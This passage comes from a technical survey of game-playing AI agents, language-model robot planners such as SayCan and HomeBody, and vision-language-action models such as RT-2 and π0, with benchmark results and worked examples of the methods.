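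For all but the most basic skills, how closely SIMA matched recorded human actions was at best a weak predictor of how well it played. The Google robot policies discussed earlier showed the same pattern, so developers in both fields have to run the agent to find out whether it works.

### SIMA 2 and the contribution of Gemini

The first SIMA had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, and it couldn't talk or reason in words. Its successor, *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025), started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's multimodal model. SIMA 2 receives video frames at 720p resolution and gets no hidden information from the game. It writes its actions as structured text, which software converts into mouse clicks, mouse movements and presses of 96 possible keys. The same text can also contain dialogue and private reasoning. When told to go to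 the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 reasoned that this meant the red one and walked there.

Most of the agent's training data is human play, which DeepMind collected in two ways. Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, where one person watched and gave instructions that the other carried out. The paired recordings are better evidence of what an instruction means, because the instruction came before the action and caused it.

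People don't usually write down their reasoning as they play, so DeepMind created "bridge data" by having the larger Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. DeepMind also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that SIMA 2 would keep its ability to converse. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check for completion.

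Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks across the ten training environments and Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. After training, SIMA 2 had roughly twice the first SIMA's success rate and came close to experienced human players. Bolton and colleagues conclude that acting competently in a 3D world requires its own training and doesn't emerge from pretraining on language and images. Their evidence supports this for the Gemini models of 2025 and this way of controlling a game.

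The game training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original Gemini model, by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on graduate-level science questions. Bolton and colleagues call these reductions modest, but the last two are large enough to matter if the aim is one model that both acts and reasons well.

### Unfamiliar games and self-generated practice

DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in two games that it had kept out of training: ASKA, a Viking survival game released in June 2024, and Minecraft, where it used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the first SIMA's in each game. SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 kinds in Minecraft, while the first SIMA did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

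For comparison, DeepMind recruited people who had played video games before but never ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. Bolton and colleagues suggest that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person who is new to the game. This is a low bar, because people learned the mechanics and layout within two or three tasks and then no longer counted as beginners. When they failed, people more often ran out of time, while SIMA 2 tended to explore badly. The web text and images used to train Gemini contain a great deal about Minecraft, so the game wasn't wholly new to SIMA 2, which makes ASKA the cleaner test.

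SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and proposes a task. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. DeepMind then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the cycle.

SIMA 2 at first passed less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks, but eventually passed all of them. Its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. However, Gemini supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from SIMA 2 learning what Gemini scores highly. A separate test, in which a person gave the instructions, is more convincing. The practised agent got much further through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings than the original SIMA 2 had, and it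 built a shelter within an hour.

DeepMind repeated the exercise in Genie 3, a model that generates explorable, photorealistic scenes. After practising in city scenes, SIMA 2 scored higher than before on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. These were mainly navigation tasks, such as finding a red mushroom, so the result provides little evidence of how well it handles objects.

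### Learning from 40,000 hours of video

NVIDIA's NitroGen learned from far more games than SIMA 2 did. Magne and colleagues noticed that some players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. Software can read the actions in these videos off the screen, so nobody has to guess them.

For NitroGen, the researchers collected 71,000 hours of gameplay video with the player's gamepad shown on screen. Their software finds the gamepad by comparing each video with about 300 templates, and a neural network then reads the buttons and joysticks frame by frame. In a test against known inputs, it read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. The joystick readings were less exact, with an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers then covered the gamepad in the training images so that NitroGen couldn't learn to copy the inputs from it.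 They also removed stretches in which the player did little, because these had taught the model to press nothing. About 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games remained.

NitroGen looks at one frame and outputs a chunk of 16 actions. Gato had to sort continuous commands into bins, but NitroGen produces joystick positions directly by a method called flow matching, which some robot models also use. In training, the computer mixes a recorded action with random noise:

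x_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · action

The network takes the mixture, the image and t as input and learns to predict the difference, action − noise. If the recorded joystick position is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the network should predict 1.2. During play there is no recorded action, so NitroGen starts from noise and takes 16 steps, each adding a sixteenth of the difference it predicts. With perfect predictions in this example, each step would add 0.075, taking the value from −0.4 to 0.8.

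To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of pretraining, then fine-tuned NitroGen on it and compared the result with a network trained only on that game. In a 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of recordings for fine-tuning, pretraining raised task completion by up to 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but by only 5% in tasks specific to that game. These gains are relative, so a 52% gain would raise a 40% completion rate to about 61%.

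This is clearer evidence of transfer than Gato's held-out tasks gave, but the skills that transferred are ones that action games share, such as dodging an attack or walking along a path. NitroGen also can't follow instructions or plan, since it reacts to a single frame.

### Finishing a whole game

Lumine 2, a much more capable game agent, appeared in December 2026. Zou (2026) reports that it finished the main stories of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. It learned from over 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It works from the screen image, controls the keyboard and mouse, and runs in real time on the same consumer graphics card as the game.

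A 23-hour story is far too long for Lumine 2's network to process at once, so the agent has two kinds of memory. One holds the last 24 seconds of frames, and the other is a longer record that covers several minutes. The longer record holds up to 15 notes on earlier scenes, actions and thoughts, according to the Japanese news report *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる* (Head Topics).

Lumine 2 also completed the main story of Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk expansion that was absent from its training data. The expansion has new missions but largely the same controls and combat as the main game, so it is an easier test than ASKA was for SIMA 2. Lumine 2 also made progress in some games it had never seen, including Honkai: Star Rail, but is not reported to have finished them. Zou attributes the recurring failures mainly to problems with memory and learning during play, and no longer to low-level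 control. However, control isn't solved for every skill. Head Topics reports that a later stage of training improved most tested skills but lowered the score for shooting.

### General-purpose models with a harness

SIMA 2, NitroGen and Lumine 2 were trained on gameplay. A general-purpose model can also play games if someone writes a harness that sends it the game's state and carries out its commands.

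In September 2026 an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through Portal, a 3D puzzle game in which the player moves between linked openings in walls and floors. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that Astra had no walkthrough or scripted help. Its training data may have included the solutions, though, since Portal came out in 2007.

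According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, Astra received screenshots and the character's position, then sent a sequence of inputs. The harness paused the game while Astra reasoned and ran it only to carry out those inputs. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 calls to the harness for about two hours of actual play, or roughly 24 seconds of waiting for every two seconds of movement. It would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's prices, although CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it. CozyBlaze says the run shouldn't count as a benchmark, but it does show that Astra could solve a long series of spatial puzzles with generous thinking time.

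Minecraft was harder for Astra. In a 141-hour test by the evaluation company Vals AI, it got further than any earlier model, but a creeper, an exploding monster, destroyed the chest holding its most valuable items and the bed that marked where it would return after dying. Astra then farmed potatoes for several hours, and Vals AI said that it "appeared defeated" (Tom's Hardware, *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*). Astra didn't go back to the long chain of steps that would have replaced the lost equipment, which explains the failure without attributing a mood to the model. Its notes also record mistakes in perception, such as taking a tall green sugarcane plant for a creeper.

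A month later, four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final opponent. This took 27.23 hours and cost $810 or $1,620, depending on which of Google's prices applies. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, the agents wrote 2,783 programs and controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a code library. A program can find out which blocks are nearby through Mineflayer, so an agent doesn't have to recognise them on a screen or aim a mouse at them. The result is strong evidence that the agents can plan over more than a day, but it shows little about their perception and control.

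ARC-AGI-3 requires even less physical skill. Its games are abstract and turn-based, and they come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%, at the "max" reasoning setting, and cost about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Astra's best score with it was 99.9%, for about $19,000, and its score at "max" was 98.6%. The model and the games were the same, so the 36-point gap at "max" comes from how the harness handles memory.

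ARC Prize also found that, with the Provider Adapter harness at that setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It can evidently learn unfamiliar rules with little trial and error. In these games, though, the same move always produces the same result, and Astra has no time limit on its turns.

### What games leave out

In NitroGen's tests, the researchers froze the game's clock while the model computed, but a robot can't pause a cup that is slipping from its grip. SIMA and Lumine 2 play without pauses, so they are better guides to physical action in this respect. Even so, Lumine 2 sends its commands in batches every 200 milliseconds, whereas a person's grip tightens on a slipping object within roughly 60 to 100 milliseconds.

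Failure in a game does little harm. Google's four Minecraft agents died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per agent, and respawned each time. Abi Raad and colleagues give this as a reason to do research in games, since they can restart the game if an agent crashes a spaceship. SIMA 2's practice in ASKA also depends on being able to fail and try again. A robot that learned to unload a dishwasher this way would break many cups, and a person would have to clean up and replace them.

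Commands also take effect far more exactly in games than on robots. A robot arm that moves less than its command specifies can miss a cup on its first reach. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra finaliza el videojuego Portal de principio a fin* (2026) compares Astra's movements in Portal to those of an aimbot, a cheating program that aims perfectly. But games aren't perfectly repeatable. When Magne and colleagues replayed a person's recorded inputs from the same starting point, the picture visibly departed from the original after about a minute in games with continuous controls and about three minutes in games with only on-off buttons.

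The largest omission in these games is physical contact. In ASKA, an agent gathers berries by walking up to the bush and pressing a key. The game then puts the berries in its inventory, so the agent never has to choose a grip, feel for slipping or avoid crushing them. SIMA 2's near-human results at "object management" measure this simplified kind of handling. Some of DeepMind's research environments, such as one in which agents build with interlocking blocks, simulate more of the physics but still simplify it. Zou's claim that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck applies to control by keyboard and mouse.

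### Evidence of transfer to robots

Developers of game agents often hope that the agents' skills will carry over to robots. Bolton and colleagues suggest that SIMA 2 might one day control a real robot through a keyboard and mouse, but they didn't test it on one. NitroGen has a closer connection to robotics because its researchers adapted the network design of GR00T N1, an NVIDIA model for humanoid robots, to play games. They didn't test whether playing games improves a robot.

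The company General Intuition is betting that video game recordings can help train robots. According to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* (November 2026), the company argues that robotics lacks anything like the web text that language models learned from, and that game recordings could fill the gap because they link actions to their consequences. The company draws on Medal, a platform to which players upload billions of clips a year, and has raised more than $650 million. Its published example, however, is a model that simulates the car-football game Rocket League. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition accepts that simulation has limits and that handling objects is still hard for robots.

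Gato is the closest there is to direct evidence on whether training on games improves physical skill. One network learned both to play games and to control a real robot arm, and it stacked blocks no better than a policy trained only for stacking. That comparison is from 2022 and used a small network, so today's much larger collections of gameplay could still help. A better test would pretrain one of two copies of a current robot policy on game recordings, then fine-tune both on the same demonstrations and run them on the same robot.

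## Language models as robot planners

A language model can write "pick up the cup", but a robot arm needs joint movements. Since 2022, roboticists have often solved this by dividing the work. A language model, the planner, chooses the next step. A separate controller, often a neural network trained on robot data, turns that step into movements. The planner may choose a step only every few seconds or less often, while the controller issues commands many times a second.

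Planning makes good use of what language models learn from the web, which has many detailed descriptions of how to clean a kitchen but very few recordings of joint angles. However, a model can't learn from web text what a particular robot can do in a particular room. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who has spilled a drink and asks a robot for help. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't use it.

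### SayCan

SayCan makes a language model, Google's PaLM, choose from a fixed list of 551 skills. Each is a short task that the robot has practised, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". The prompt sets up a dialogue in which the user makes a request and the robot's answer begins "I would: 1." SayCan then calculates the probability that PaLM assigns to each skill's description as the next words.

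PaLM's probabilities contain no information about the room. A second network therefore estimates, from the robot's camera image, the chance that each skill would succeed right now. This estimate is the affordance. Google trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it didn't. With rewards like these, the reward the network learns to expect is the same as the probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

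score = p(the skill is a useful next step) × p(the skill would succeed now)

A skill that fails makes no progress, so the product estimates the chance that attempting this skill will move the task forward.

Suppose the robot is across the room from the spill and can't see a sponge. PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The robot can hardly pick up a sponge that isn't in view, so that skill has an affordance of 0.1. It is good at driving around and looking, so finding a sponge gets 0.9. Picking up the sponge therefore scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and finding one scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The robot goes looking for a sponge, even though PaLM gave that skill the lower probability. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the dialogue and scores every skill again. With the sponge now in view, picking it up will probably score highest. This continues until the top-scoring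 option is "done".

Because PaLM's probability for each step is multiplied by the step's affordance, a low affordance can rule out a step that PaLM rates as likely, but a high one can't make up for a probability near zero. PaLM also receives no images of the kitchen, so something visible there can affect the plan only if it changes a skill's affordance.

### Knowing the steps and performing them

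Google tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-finger gripper. Three people judged whether the chosen steps would fulfil the instruction, and three judged whether the robot fulfilled it. In both cases, two of the three had to agree. The robot had learned its skills in a mock kitchen, and Google tested it there and in the real office kitchen that the mock one copied.

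| Instructions | Number | Planned (mock) | Executed (mock) | Planned (real) | Executed (real) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One skill ("let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Explicit ("move the rice chips to the far counter") | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| All 101 | 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

From the mock kitchen to the real one, planning success fell by three points, well within the margin of error, while execution success fell by 14. Assuming the robot succeeded only when its plan was right, it carried out about 88% of its good plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one. PaLM's planning carried over to the new room better than the robot's execution did.

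The gap between planning and execution was widest when Google added skills for drawers. SayCan planned all 21 drawer instructions correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because the controller failed somewhere in the chain of movements.

The planner also made mistakes in choosing steps. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of these errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance estimates. These figures exclude failures of movement. On long instructions, PaLM often chose "done" too early, for example after fetching one of two objects. It also had trouble with requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple", but did better when prompted to write a short explanation before choosing.

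SayCan needed both its language-model planner and its affordances. Without affordances, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. When Google removed the planner and gave the whole instruction directly to the control policy, the robot completed none of the 101 tasks. Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model, FLAN, lowered the rate of successful execution in the mock kitchen from 74% to 61%, so the quality of the planner did affect the robot's performance. But Understanding Robots, a publication on robotics, concludes that generating the movements was the bigger bottleneck for many real tasks, and the drawer results fit that view.

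### Feedback, programs and sensor data

SayCan has no direct way to detect whether a skill worked. If the gripper closes on nothing, the dialogue still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, and PaLM may well select "bring it to you" next. *Inner Monologue* (2022) extended SayCan by feeding results back to the language model in words. According to Ahn and colleagues, the feedback can come from software that detects success, from a description of the scene or from a person. After a report that the grasp failed, the planner can retry it. This works only as well as the detector, since after a false report of success the planner still treats the failed step as complete.

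A fixed list of skills is also restrictive, since it is unlikely to include a task as specific as lining up cups ten centimetres apart. *Code as Policies* (2022), also from Google, has the language model write a short Python program instead. For the cups, the program could use an object detector to find them, calculate a target position for each one and call a pick-and-place function in a loop. The prompt contains a few example commands with matching code. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist yet, it writes that function next. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that such programs can also contain branches and feedback loops, so the robot can react to what its cameras show without another call to the language model.

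A robot can fail even when its program is correct. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and other inputs, identifies the connection to the physical world as the central bottleneck. Code consists of exact symbols, but movement is continuous and partly random, and it depends on the robot's shape, calibration and contact with objects. If the camera's calibration is off by two centimetres, a correct program will put every cup two centimetres from its target.

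Google's PaLM-E (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) fed sensor data directly into the planner. It turned camera images, the robot's state and 3D representations of the scene into vectors and inserted them among the words of a prompt, so the planner could take account of anything visible in the image. But PaLM-E still outputs text, and *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) notes that it relies on separate short-horizon policies to move the robot.

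PaLM-E also did better when it was trained on web images, language and robot data together than when it was trained on single tasks. Gato mostly lacked this kind of transfer. The transfer helped PaLM-E decide what to do, but it does not show that training on web images improves a robot's grip.

Google DeepMind has since developed planners of this kind called Gemini Robotics-ER, where ER stands for "embodied reasoning". *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines this as the ability to connect objects and spatial concepts to the real world and use them for robotics. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs version 1.5 of the planner with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. *ABot-ER* (2026) introduced a similar planner and describes such models as returning a judgement about the scene, an ordered plan, or coordinates in the image. Coordinates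 let the planner mark one of five similar cups, which is much harder to do reliably in words.

### Testing the planner without hands

To measure planning alone, researchers have to keep the controller's failures from affecting the result. One way is to give the planner skills that always work. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing robots, marks the points where a hand can grasp each object and leaves low-level control to future research. A good score there is evidence that the planner chooses steps well, but a real robot hand might still drop the object.

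*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a real robot that was too simple to need a learned controller. The robot was small and wheeled, with a camera and no arms, and it had to help deliver butter. The language model could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and exchange messages with people, while built-in software avoided obstacles. Each model attempted six tasks five times each. Three people who didn't know the building did the same tasks through a web page with the same tools.

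The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of trials, Claude Opus 4.1 in 37% and GPT-5 in 30%. People averaged 95%. In one task, the user had moved away from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. No model did this in any trial, while people always did. In another task, the robot had to wait until the user confirmed that they had taken the butter. Models succeeded in 10% of these trials and people in 67%. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery.

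Other failures were spatial. Given a limit of four metres per move, the models repeatedly picked points in a straight line towards the goal, ignoring walls. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the goal in three of five trials, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed attempts had let the robot drift around a corner.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 27% (8 successes out of 30), while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% (12 out of 30). Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for embodied reasoning didn't help on these tasks, but the evidence is weak. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the ER model may not be based on Pro, since it responds about as quickly as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results also date from October 2025, and the companies involved had all released much stronger models by the time of the HomeBody and RoboMME tests about a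 year later.

Sharrock and colleagues nevertheless argue that the controller limits most current demonstrations. Figure's Helix uses a planner with only seven billion parameters, and unloading a dishwasher doesn't seem to require a more capable one. The overview *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) puts more weight on planning, arguing that much of remote operators' work for home robots such as 1X's NEO is interpreting what the household wants, deciding where things belong, ordering the steps and checking the result. But an operator who steers the robot's arms, as in Joanna Stern's test of NEO, also supplies the dexterity, so reliance on operators doesn't show whether the robot lacks planning ability or dexterity.

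### HomeBody

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a strong planner still needs a learned vision-language-action (VLA) model to carry out its plans. The team, from Stanford and Caltech, connected GPT-6 Astra directly to a library of skills on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. Astra decides what to do and where, and software on a laptop calculates how the arm should move.

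The robot first explores the kitchen while Astra chooses where to look. Astra then uses the camera images and laser scans to build a digital copy of the room in a simulator. The copy serves as a memory of places the robot can't currently see. In one demonstration, a person asked for their medicine without saying where it was. The system found the drawer in its stored images, opened it with the robot's right hand and gave the person the medicine. It then threw away a spoiled carton with the left hand. In the other, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and discarded old milk and juice cartons. The team had collected no training data in that kitchen.

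HomeBody chooses among ready-made skills, as SayCan did, but handles failure differently. If the hand misses an object, the robot tries again with another grip or from another spot. If that doesn't help, the skill reports the problem to Astra, which can change the plan.

The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung lists the system's weaknesses, most of which the researchers reported. The robot stands still between actions while Astra computes in the cloud, its finger motors overheat during long use, and building the digital copy takes time and money. Some video of the drawer skill plays at 14 times real speed. The team had shown only two tasks, both in one laboratory kitchen.

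### A planner, a policy and a monitor

Another system from Stanford tries to avoid most of those pauses. In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, Chen, Fang and Liu (2026) combined three models for RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that require a robot arm to remember something, such as which container hides a cube after the containers are swapped.

GPT-6 Astra chooses one step at a time and, where needed, gives the target's position in the image. Astra keeps no memory between calls, so each request includes the history the task needs, which may be a demonstration video, earlier camera frames or a list of completed steps. The policy π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, carries out the step in chunks of 16 movements. After each chunk, a small monitor checks whether the step is finished. It compares recent frames with an image from the start of the step, so it can recognise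 a repeated action as a new one. If the step isn't finished, π0.5 continues with the same instruction and a fresh camera image. Once it is finished, Astra chooses the next step.

The system succeeded in 633 of 800 episodes (79.13%). It called Astra an average of 3.63 times per episode, whereas calling it before every chunk would have required about 25 calls. An episode lasted about 81 seconds, partly because the software left at least 20 seconds between calls.

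### Finding the source of a failure

One way to separate planning failures from control failures is to give the controller correct steps and see how often it still fails. RoboMME's developers did this with the simulator's own answers, and Chen and colleagues compare their system with that result and others:

| Source of the steps for π0.5 | Success on RoboMME |
| --- | --- |
| No planner | 17.93% |
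| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.56% |
| A small model fine-tuned for RoboMME | 32.70% |
| GPT-6 Astra with the monitor | 79.13% |
| Correct steps from the simulator | 84.08% |

The first three systems failed mostly because they lacked a correct plan, since the same policy succeeded far more often when given correct steps. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner worked worse than using no planner, presumably because its steps were often wrong and the policy followed them. SayCan's drawer tasks failed mostly in execution, so whether the planner or the policy is weaker depends on the task. With correct steps, π0.5 still failed in about 16% of episodes, and a better planner wouldn't prevent those failures. The comparison is rough because the planners also differed in their inputs and in how often they replanned.

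Two tasks account for almost half of Astra's 167 failures, and they seem to have different causes. In InsertPeg, the arm has to push a peg into a hole. It succeeded in 9 of 50 episodes and mostly ran out of time in the rest. The success rate for InsertPeg's task group was only three points higher with correct steps, which suggests that the controller caused the failures. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports a separate test in which Astra commanded the gripper itself and succeeded at InsertPeg in 92% of episodes. Astra could evidently work out what the task required, but the two systems differed in too many other ways to isolate π0.5 as the cause.

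In StopCube, the robot has to press a button when a moving cube passes a target for, say, the third time. The robot also succeeded in only 9 of 50 episodes, but correct steps appear to help a lot in this task, since it accounts for most of a 14-point gap in its group. This suggests that the problem is the counting or the timing, and so lies in the planner or its link with the controller. Chen and colleagues haven't yet traced the individual failures, so both diagnoses are tentative.

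The link between the planner and controller can fail even when both work. When Chen and colleagues let the simulator run during Astra's calls, π0.5 used up its permitted movements in most episodes before Astra answered. They therefore paused the simulator during each call, so they haven't tested the system in scenes that change while Astra computes. The monitor can also fail by reporting a step as finished too soon. The error then enters the list of completed steps, which Astra uses to make later decisions.

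A planner may also lack basic information about the body it directs. During the Butter-Bench tests, language models steered the wheeled robot towards stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. Even then, one model drove closer to some stairs to take a photograph that would warn people about them, misjudged the movement and drove the robot over the edge.

Changing the software that connects a model to a robot can improve results without a better model. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test by the evaluation group Robocurve in which Astra directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. New software let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another model response each time. Astra then succeeded in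 all 10 attempts and took a median of four minutes.

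## Vision-language-action models

Planners such as SayCan pass their steps to a separate controller, which learns nothing from the web text and photographs that the planner trained on. A vision-language-action model (VLA) combines planning and control in one network. Developers take a vision-language model, which reads images and text and produces text, and train it further on robot recordings until it can output movements.

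### RT-2: movements written as text

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "vision-language-action model". The team, at Google DeepMind, converted two existing vision-language models to control robots without adding parameters: PaLI-X, in versions with 5 and 55 billion parameters, and PaLM-E, with 12 billion. RT-2 receives a camera image and a question about what action the robot should take to, say, pick up the sponge. It outputs a string of eight whole numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".

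The first number signals the end of the task. The next three are the gripper's displacement along three axes, the three after that are its rotation, and the last is how far it opens. Like Gato, RT-2 sorts numbers into bins. It does this for all but the first, dividing each range into 256 equal bins.

Suppose the gripper should move 3.2 cm along one axis, and that a single command can move it up to 5 cm in either direction. Dividing this 10 cm range into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.4 mm wide. The displacement is 8.2 cm above the bottom of the range, and 8.2/10 × 256 = 209.9, so it falls in bin 209, counting from 0. The middle of that bin is 3.18 cm, so converting the bin number back into a movement introduces an error of about 0.2 mm. Errors of about a centimetre are acceptable when loading a dish rack, so rounding is a minor problem for this kind of task.

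In PaLI-X, every whole number up to 1,000 already had its own token, so 209 is represented by the token for "209". PaLM-E's vocabulary had no such tokens, so Brohan and colleagues overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. As with Gato, training is next-token prediction on recorded movements. When the robot is running, the software lets the model choose only among valid action tokens, so it can't respond with a sentence when asked to move.

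The largest version of RT-2 was too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran on a cloud service that returned one to three commands a second. The version with 5 billion parameters returned about five a second. At three commands a second, commands arrive 333 milliseconds apart, and a person tightens their grip on a slipping cup in much less time than that.

### What web training added

Brohan and colleagues kept training RT-2 on captions and questions about pictures while it learned from robot recordings. Robot data made up about half of the training mixture for the version built on PaLI-X and two-thirds for the version built on PaLM-E. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier policy with 35 million parameters trained on the same robot data but without vision-language pretraining.

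| Model | Familiar tasks | Unseen objects, easy | Unseen objects, hard | Average over all unseen conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-1 | 92% | 31% | 43% | 32% |
| RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) | 91% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) | 93% | 84% | 76% | 62% |

The "hard" objects were more unusual or difficult to grip, such as an egg separator and a chew toy. The last column also covers new backgrounds and surroundings. RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on familiar tasks but did about twice as well in new conditions.

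RT-1 is a far smaller network, but a second comparison suggests that size alone doesn't explain this. When Brohan and colleagues trained the 5-billion-parameter network on robot data from scratch, it succeeded in 9% of trials in unseen conditions. When they started from the pretrained weights, it succeeded in 42%. Mixing web data into the robot training raised this to 44%, which could easily be chance, but it raised the 55-billion-parameter version from 52% to 63%.

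RT-2 could also follow commands that used ideas that did not appear in the robot recordings, such as to push a can onto a picture of a heart or move an apple to the cup of the same colour. The PaLI-X version succeeded in 60% of these trials, compared with 17% for RT-1. RT-2 also picked the correct one of two bags when told to pick up the bag about to fall off the table.

RT-2 did not learn any new movements from the web. Brohan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the tasks it did poorly included grasping an object by its handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In a test where the robot had to push objects around a table, it reached the correct object, a pen, but pushed it so that it rolled off the edge. RT-2 might therefore identify the cup with a heart on it in a crowded sink and still be unable to pick it up by the handle.

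### Action chunks in π0

RT-2 generates eight tokens for each movement. This is too slow for folding laundry, where the arms need up to 50 commands a second. π0 (October 2024), Physical Intelligence's first general policy, controls robots that need as many as 18 numbers per command. With RT-2's method, it would have to generate up to 900 tokens, one at a time, for every second of movement.

The network in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by producing an action chunk of 50 movements at once. It builds on PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and adds an "action expert" with 300 million. Both belong to the same transformer but have separate weights. PaliGemma processes the instruction and images from two or three cameras. The action expert processes joint angles and the planned movements, and can use everything PaliGemma has computed.

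Because information doesn't flow back from the movements to the images and words, the computer can process the images once and reuse the result while it works on the chunk. On a consumer graphics card, encoding three camera images takes 14 milliseconds, processing them together with the instruction and joint angles takes 32, and producing the movements takes 27. The total is 73 milliseconds for a chunk that contains one second of movement on a robot running at 50 commands a second.

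The robot carries out the first 25 movements, which take half a second, and then π0 computes a new chunk of movements from fresh images. Some slower arms carry out 16 movements over 0.8 seconds. π0 receives no new images during these movements, so it can't react if a cup starts to slide. Black and colleagues tried averaging overlapping chunks, a common way to smooth the motion, but π0 performed worse.

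In June 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced a different remedy called real-time chunking. The computer works out the next chunk while the arm is still carrying out the current one, and fits the new movements to those already under way. This removes pauses and jerks between chunks, but not the delay between image and movement.

### How noise becomes a trajectory

π0 produces its chunks by flow matching, the method that NitroGen uses for joystick positions. The reason for using it is easiest to see when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose a pan stands between the gripper and a cup, and half the people who recorded demonstrations went around it on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output the single movement with the smallest average squared error will learn the average of the two, which goes straight into the pan. RT-2's bins avoid this because the network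 can give both "left" and "right" a high probability. Flow matching also keeps both options, but without bins or long strings of tokens.

Training works as it does for NitroGen. With τ between 0 and 1, the computer mixes a recorded chunk A with random noise ε:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network v_θ receives the mixture, τ and the observation o. Training minimises

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

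where E is the average over recordings, noise and values of τ. (Black and colleagues print the target A − ε as ε − A, but that sign doesn't fit their own rule for generating movements.) To generate a chunk, π0 starts with pure noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the network's prediction.

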